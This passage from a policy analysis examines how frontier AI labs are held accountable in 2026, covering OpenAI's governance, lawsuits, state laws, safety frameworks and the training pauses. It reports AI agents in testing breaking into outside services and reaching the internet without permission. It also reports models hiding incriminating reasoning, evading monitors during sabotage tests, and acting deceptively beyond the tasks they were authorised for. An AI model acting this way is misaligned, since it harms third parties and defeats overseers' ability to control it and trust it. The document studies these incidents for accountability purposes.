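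A club treasurer is accountable in this sense if they present the accounts at the annual meeting, answer members' questions and can lose the post, but not if they only pin the accounts to a noticeboard.

NASA and DARPA meet the definition because they depend on Congress for money. Their leaders explain their plans in budget requests and hearings, committees question them, auditors examine the spending, and Congress can cut the next budget. However, Congress can't ask about a problem it hasn't heard of, and NASA kept its harsh review of North American from the Senate committee before the Apollo fire. Congress could still question DARPA's spending even when a program had no clear end result, and with Apollo it could also ask whether the landing was on schedule.

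Holding a frontier lab to its stated mission falls to its own board, the courts, and the officials who enforce state and federal law. No legislature votes on the lab's budget, and sales are a poor check on its mission.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's legal form alone gives outsiders little to enforce. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group, which has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Such a company must consider the interests of society as well as those of its shareholders. But its board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes (Ebrahim, 2026).

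California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Rob Bonta, who holds the office, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of promises. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, includes these terms:

- The nonprofit's board appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
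- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The business must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission.
- Members of a nonprofit board committee will be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers of the business every quarter.
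- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the mission of the business.
- The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes about the agreement.

On paper, these terms cover most of Bovens's definition. OpenAI has to explain itself in reports and meetings, the attorney general can ask questions, and a court can pass judgement. The consequences are less clear, because the agreement sets no fines and doesn't specify what would happen if a report showed no progress.

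OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general also requires the business to keep publishing OpenAI's charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. The publication requirement doesn't make that promise enforceable, but it gives the attorney general a good reason to ask about it.

OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not explained when or why the committee stepped in.

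The committee's power to halt a release would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the models involved were still in testing. The agreement also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the safety and security actions of the business, which might cover tests and training. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders don't know how far the right extends. They also don't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff to oversee the business.

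The two boards also have almost the same members. The agreement gave the nonprofit a year to add a second director, besides Kolter, who was not also on the business's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a matching condition. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to that seat in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

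This weakens the nonprofit's strongest power, which is to remove the directors of the business. If it considered removing them for neglecting the mission, nine of the 11 people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their closest colleagues. The nonprofit also owns about a quarter of the business, a stake worth nearly $200 billion, so a delay that hurts the business can reduce the money the nonprofit has for charity.

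One argument for some overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know what the business is doing, whereas managers could easily keep information from a fully separate board. The agreement addresses this problem differently, by letting Kolter attend every meeting of the business's board and see the information its directors receive. More directors could have the same access without joining that board.

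In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, a much stronger measure than delaying a model. The board had the legal power to do this but could not make the decision last, and Altman returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust's small group of trustees, who are not directors and own no shares in the company, can appoint a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority.

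The trustees therefore have less reason to protect the share price than OpenAI's nonprofit does, and they can replace a director without voting on their own jobs. But they act mainly by appointing directors, so a trustee who objected to a particular model would have to rely on the board to stop it. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trustees have no clearer test of success than OpenAI's directors, since Anthropic's stated purpose is also to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

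### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, asked a court to hold it to its original mission. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

Michigan Public (2026) reported that the remedies Musk wanted might have required OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also sought to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that his donations came without conditions and that he therefore had no charitable trust to enforce.

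The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, because it first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years from when he learned of the alleged breach, and he sued in 2024. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete until 2023, when a Microsoft investment led OpenAI to remove its limits on profits. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had waited too long. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

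The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, argued that the decision was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult.

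Still, the trial made OpenAI's leaders explain themselves in public. Altman and Brockman testified, and Musk's lawyers obtained a journal Brockman kept in the company's early years. Kolter's account of the delayed models comes from the same proceedings. In Bovens's terms, the court made the company answer questions but did not pass judgement on its conduct or impose a consequence.

The case also shows the drawbacks of relying on a private person to enforce a mission. Musk runs a rival AI company, which gave OpenAI an easy way to attack his motives. He also had to show that his own gifts had created a trust, whereas an attorney general, whose job includes supervising charities, does not need to have donated anything.

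### California's suit over OpenAI's agents

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its business on 16 November 2026. His complaint centres on the break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents that summer. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). These allegations have not been proven.

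The suit followed a dispute over information. Bonta's office had opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in late September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Derek Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, CyberScoop, 2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list of incidents it knew about. If that is true, the attorney general had the same problem as the Senate committee before the Apollo fire, but with stronger legal tools.

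EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each proven violation and an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change what it does. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they took roughly 17,000 actions. The penalty for the attack would be $1.75 million if the court counted each agent as one violation, or $42.5 million if it counted each action. Both sums are tiny for a company worth about $800 billion, so the injunction matters much more.

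A judge can decide this case without knowing what AGI is, because the main questions are whether OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and whether it misled people about its precautions. Courts answer similar questions about chemical plants and car makers.

The *OpenAI Report Card* says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The FTC wants to know whether leading AI companies are illegally putting consumers at risk. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation into OpenAI, following scrutiny of Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI.

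### The suit to stop more capable models

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of SpaceX. They asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

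The plaintiffs' case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the development of AGI or superintelligence. The plaintiffs quote warnings by the companies' executives as evidence of the danger. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

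Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission, while these plaintiffs object to a central part of it. If they win, the definition of AGI will matter in court, because a judge who ordered a company not to develop AGI would need to specify what it must not build. OpenAI's charter, Google DeepMind's levels and the Hendrycks group's score could each lead to a different conclusion about the same model.

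The plaintiffs also ask for limits that don't depend on the term "AGI". EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) says they want to bar more capable systems and prevent AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own. "More capable" is easier to judge than "AGI", but a court would still have to choose a model for comparison and a set of tests, since a new model might write better software than its predecessor but give worse medical advice. A judge may also hesitate to settle national policy on AI in a case about unfair competition.

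### State laws on safety frameworks

Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws regulating the companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53 is already in force. The New York details below come from *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, and the Illinois details come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

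| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

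Under SB 53, a large developer must also follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a lab's framework says that an outside group will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the lab releases a model without that test, the state can sue the lab.

A frontier lab writes most of the promises it can be held to. If its framework says only that it "may" consult outside experts, the lab can choose not to without breaking the law. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the lab to promise less.

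OpenAI may have taken this route. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version that leaves out the older commitment to stop further development of a model with critical capabilities. The new document also says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one commits it to working with third parties. OpenAI has not dropped the older framework, and it paused some training in 2026 when a model approached the critical level for cyber operations. But if the critics read the documents correctly, the stopping condition is in the document less likely to be enforced under SB 53.

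After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for a stricter law, with independent audits and shutdown controls. In November it also invited four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These groups can probably learn far more than an official who reads a published framework, but they are there because OpenAI agreed to it, whereas Illinois's audits will be compulsory.

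None of the three laws requires a lab to say what result would fulfil its mission, or when it would conclude that it had failed. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that a lab had kept every promise in its framework without learning whether the lab was any closer to fulfilling its mission.

### Does a vague mission escape accountability?

The events of 2026 suggest that a lab with a vague mission can still be held to account. OpenAI's leaders had to testify before a jury, and the company faced subpoenas, a state lawsuit and a federal investigation, all without an agreed definition of AGI. Musk lost because he sued too late, not because the mission was too vague to enforce.

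Charities often have vague purposes. A food bank may exist "to relieve hunger", a task that no result would complete. If its director spends donations on a holiday home, an attorney general can act without working out how much hunger remains. Similarly, OpenAI's agreement with California requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Two directors may disagree about what benefits humanity, but both would break the rule if they released a risky model to please investors. It would be hard to prove why they did it, which is one reason access to board records matters.

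A vague mission protects a lab much more from questions about results than from questions about procedures. Bovens (2005) wrote that an actor can report to the forum it answers to on how it performed its tasks, on outcomes, or on its procedures. A lab can describe its tests and safety reviews without a success criterion, and outsiders can check whether the description is true. To report on outcomes, however, it has to say which ones count.

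OpenAI's annual public report is supposed to cover this. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Such a report might describe a billion users, several scientific discoveries and large charitable grants, in a year when many office workers lost their jobs to AI. Readers could disagree about whether this was clear progress toward benefiting all of humanity or a step backwards. The attorney general could challenge a false number, but he would find it very hard to show that the company was failing at its mission.

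A clear criterion would solve the problem only if somebody also had the power to ask about it. California's attorney general already has some of that power. The agreement commits OpenAI to give his office timely information about its "progress towards its mission", so he can ask at any quarterly meeting what the company is measuring and what result would count as failure.

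## Stopping conditions labs have set for themselves, and the halts of 2026

Frontier labs have been much more specific about danger than about success, and some of their safety frameworks include promises to stop. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. Those decisions are the best available test of whether such promises influence what a lab does.

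### How a safety framework works

A town might promise to close its riverside road when the river reaches three metres, unless the flood barriers are up. Three metres is the threshold, reading the gauge each morning is the test, and the barriers are the safeguard.

A safety framework works in much the same way. The threshold is a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon, and the lab's staff test new models for it. If a model has the ability, the lab has to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, watching for users who try to get around the refusals, and protecting the model's files from theft. If the safeguards are not good enough, the lab has to hold back the release. At the highest thresholds, it may also have to stop developing the model.

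A halt is a last resort, and a lab that always has its safeguards ready in time never needs one. If a framework has never stopped anything, outsiders usually can't tell whether it is working well or whether its thresholds are so high, or its tests so weak, that nothing will ever trigger a halt.

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

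### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This was the first time that leading AI companies had jointly promised to stop at some level of danger.

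The commitments are clear about the consequence, but each company chooses what to measure, sets its own thresholds, and judges its own models. If two companies built equally dangerous models, one could stop and the other continue without either breaking its commitments. The commitments are also voluntary, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Some of these frameworks fall short of what the companies promised in Seoul. Amazon, Naver and xAI all signed a commitment that covers both development and deployment, but when METR compared the frameworks, theirs set conditions only for halting deployment.

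### Three frameworks and the four questions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in effect when GPT-6 Astra arrived. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | The overall risk from its models, in regular Risk Reports | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and signs that a model could escape human control |
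| What result counts? | No fixed result that obliges Anthropic to stop on its own | A "High" or "Critical" level of ability | A "critical capability level" in any area |
| Who decides? | Company leaders, with outside review of some reports | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google's internal review bodies |
| What follows? | Publication of the risks, and a delay in limited circumstances | Safeguards at High, and a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified stronger ones | A review of the safety case before release, and before some large-scale internal use |

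A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants.

OpenAI's thresholds are the most detailed of the three. For example, a model reaches Critical in self-improvement if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if it speeds up progress so much that a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. The speed-up has to last for several months, so OpenAI might confirm that a model had crossed this threshold only after months of such fast progress, which is why it calls this measure a "lagging indicator".

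Other thresholds depend on vague words. To reach Critical in cybersecurity, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets. One examiner might count three systems as many, while another might require thirty. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also called it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need before accepting its safeguards against misuse.

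OpenAI does not rely on test scores alone either. Staff set "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance, but the internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a holistic judgement from all the evidence. This is reasonable, because users may later find ways to get more out of a model, and OpenAI therefore treats any single test as a lower limit on what the model can do. But the discretion that lets the group look past a low score also lets it discount a high one.

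None of the three companies gives an outsider the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those leaders and can halt a release.

The promised halt at Critical is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI must "halt further development" only until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so it could resume before putting them in place. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI does require working safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger while it develops a Critical model, but the company itself judges what is sufficient.

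### What became of the promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had the best-known promise to pause. It grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

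In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the third level to exclude certain threats from company insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. A lab that can revise a standard a week before it has to meet it will rarely have to pause, though this particular change may have been sensible, since few companies can stop a determined insider.

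On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. The new policy separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do on its own. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and rules for outside review of those reports. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought the company was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

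Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had once hoped for. Firstpost reports that it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. People inside the company also argued that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. Anthropic (2026) described the revision as the result of more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

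Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only if the lab keeps it when stopping would hurt the lab. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments could be trusted. Others now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

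Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, because a pause by one lab does not remove the danger from other labs. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could have included an exception for them from the start. Adding one when the promise became inconvenient gave people a reason to doubt its next promise. Still, a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so, and Anthropic did.

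Anthropic's remaining promise to delay is hard to check because outsiders would have to know whether its leaders believed they were ahead, and several labs release models of similar ability within weeks of one another. OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer project applies only when a rival is ahead. Both labs have a reason to misjudge who is ahead, since doing so could let them avoid acting on their promises.

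### If rivals do not take the same precautions

Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The other two labs have also allowed themselves to do less if their rivals do less.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

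These conditions slow a race to the bottom, but they don't rule it out. Suppose OpenAI takes ten precautions and a rival releases a similar model with four. OpenAI could drop to five and still be more careful than the rival. If a third company then released a model with two, OpenAI could drop to three. Each cut could meet the conditions if OpenAI judged that the danger already existed and that the cut added little to it.

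Google DeepMind's clause is looser. The company describes some of its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company takes them. Whether it adopts the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind doesn't state how many must do so, or commit to announcing when it has decided against a precaution.

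All three labs are right that each bears the full burden of its own caution while everybody shares the benefit. A limit they all accepted could solve this problem. Until they have one, a promise that depends on what rivals do is of little use to an outsider, because the lab can usually point to a less careful rival.

### The July pause

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July 2026 and shut down the agents responsible. The agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026).

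OpenAI responded in stages, which it described on 18 August. It first stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, but continued smaller training runs, other research and product work.

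OpenAI's announcements do not name the person or committee that made the decision. The company also did not say whether it had followed the procedure in its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The evidence about Astra cannot explain why the pause began, because OpenAI started the pause in late July and concluded only on the evening of 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Astra was not involved in the attack, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above High. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman wrote that the incident showed the company had "underestimated" its models' cyber capabilities in the real world.

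During the pause, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other systems. It also expanded the software that monitors its models. The company estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and said the wider security work had been very costly and had greatly delayed its research.

One of OpenAI's new rules comes close to a checkable stopping condition. If the monitoring software flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies the trigger, who responds and what they do, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. But it applies to one activity at a time, and only OpenAI's staff can check whether the teams follow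 it.

The condition for restarting the largest run was much less exact: more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, more than five weeks after discovering the attack. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company had put new safety and security requirements in place before the restart.

The same post includes a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra was better behaved in that situation. But in August OpenAI had not announced a score that would allow the run to restart, so outsiders could not check whether the result met the requirement.

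### GPT-6 Astra reaches the top threshold

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had, making it the first model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

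The Preparedness Framework now required a halt until OpenAI had specified stronger safeguards. The 2025 text has a High standard for security but no Critical one, so OpenAI had to write one with the model already in development. OpenAI had said in the framework that it would probably update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it.

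On 7 August OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and allowed other work to continue. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, but a significant amount of work was still waiting. The company moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

It is unclear whether this complied with the framework, because the framework does not define "specified". OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards on 7 August, when it announced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's files, and monitoring of all Astra's agentic work. In that case, the required halt was over as soon as it began. A stricter reader could reply that a list of security measures is not a standard without a requirement for how well each one must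 work.

The timing also made the rule easier to satisfy. For more than three weeks, OpenAI's official position was that Astra *might* be Critical. It confirmed the rating in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so it never called Astra definitely Critical while admitting that the safeguards fell short. OpenAI did take precautions during those weeks without waiting for confirmation. But a rule that applies only to confirmed cases gives a lab a reason to delay confirming them.

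When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model respected security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was harder to trick into giving dangerous help. But it also reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors.

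The framework also requires OpenAI's case for its safeguards to hold up even if a High or Critical model can undermine them. The company thought the risk might be largely confined to tasks that require little reasoning, and it pointed out that the model evaded monitors mainly when told to. Those are plausible reasons for going ahead, but the framework doesn't set a level of evasion that would have blocked the release.

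### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another agent in testing got onto the internet without permission. It was working on an information-search task and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and said it was again pausing training of its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

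The incident did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face. It mattered because OpenAI had spent part of the summer closing off routes to the internet, and had then judged its new controls good enough to resume. The company acknowledged that the incident had exposed a gap in its network restrictions, so its judgement was at least partly wrong.

This halt was broader than the July one in some respects. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that the company had stopped all use of its most capable models until it strengthened its systems. He appears to have meant internal use, since customers could still use OpenAI's released models.

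OpenAI gave two versions of its condition for restarting training. In its technical report, it said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It told the Associated Press that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

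The technical version is better because an engineer can try the old route to the internet and see whether it still works, although somebody still has to decide how much red-teaming is enough. Because confidence is a state of mind, OpenAI's leaders could have become confident after a day or remained doubtful for a year, and outsiders could not have shown that they were wrong to resume.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days if it began on the day of the incident, or six if it began on the day of the announcement. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October. People exposed to the risk would want to hear that work had resumed, and why the company thought it was safe, sooner than three weeks later.

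By then OpenAI had barred all internet access for frontier training, which is a stronger remedy than closing a single gap and easier for an inspector to check. It had also begun using its strongest models to search for weaknesses in its own research systems. OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that these models had found new ways to reach the internet and escape isolated systems. The search also turned up a flaw in widely used software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

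METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, from 22 October, describes three weeks of tests by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring and learned that the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. In August OpenAI had written that its earlier monitoring focused especially on frontier reinforcement learning runs but did not cover all of them. The report suggests that outsiders with deep access can learn things that a company's own announcements leave unclear. It covers the system as it stood on 21 July, so it does not show that OpenAI resumed too early in October.

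Outside assessors may also notice incidents that OpenAI has not disclosed. Transluce, one of the groups that OpenAI later invited to assess its models from the inside, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If a halt depends on OpenAI recognising its own failures, it will start late when the company misses one.

During this pause, OpenAI argued for a stricter approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. Labs would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run would stay halted until someone made the case for it, much as an Apollo flight could not launch until it had passed its reviews. But OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to formalize the practices.

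### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

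This halt affected a release, and OpenAI did not present it as a ban on training similar models. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* noted that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The episode resembles a phase gate more than a pause, since one design failed its test and the company moved on to another.

By then OpenAI was requiring its most advanced models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them. If OpenAI set the standards for GPT-6.1 Astra before it saw the results, its halt of the model was the closest any of the 2026 halts came to combining a success criterion with a stopping condition. The model had to behave well enough to release, and it didn't. However, without knowing the pass mark and the model's score, outsiders can't check the decision or tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or an easier one.

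Shelving the model must have been expensive, since OpenAI had already trained it and rivals were releasing their own. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November description of its safeguards from research to release, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is some evidence that internal test results can lead OpenAI to set aside its commercial plans.

### Did a written condition cause any of these halts?

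| | July pause | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents attacked outside services | An agent reached the internet without permission | Poor results in alignment tests |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning | Training and internal use of the most capable models | The planned October release |
| How long | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | 6 to 11 days | A later model came out in November |
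| Restart condition | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment | A closed gap and more red-teaming | Not announced |
| Public condition that required it | None | None | None with a stated pass mark |

OpenAI made all three decisions itself and also judged when it was safe to resume.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require the July pause. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, and no model had yet reached Critical. The framework mentions, under cybersecurity, the danger that a capable model might get around the systems meant to contain it, but the response it prescribes is better safeguards. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework commits it only to check the information and review the safeguards.

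The incidents were also small by the standards of the framework, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that. OpenAI was right not to wait for a disaster of that size, and in July it did more than its written rules required.

The framework had its clearest effect on 7 August, when OpenAI stopped some work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical threshold. The company had written that threshold years before it had a model that could reach it. Without the threshold, staff might have spent August arguing about whether Astra's test results were worrying.

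These events give some support to people who trust the labs. OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals and still released Astra in September, which weakens the argument that a lab cannot pause alone, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic's worry about falling behind applies more to a pause of many months, which no frontier lab has yet tried.

A skeptic can point out that both pauses followed incidents that would have been hard to hide. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, and by late September outside researchers were finding traces of OpenAI's agents on other organisations' systems. A model that became dangerous without breaking into anything would create much less pressure to stop. Written thresholds exist mainly for that case. The only time one applied, OpenAI restricted some of the work, continued the rest and released the model within a month.

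OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. It could decide now which kinds of incident would lead it to pause.

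## Proposals for shared limits on how capable models become

If all frontier labs accepted the same limit, none could use a less careful rival as an excuse. But they would first need a measure that works for all their models. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed such a measure and published its own scores.

### OpenAI's proposal

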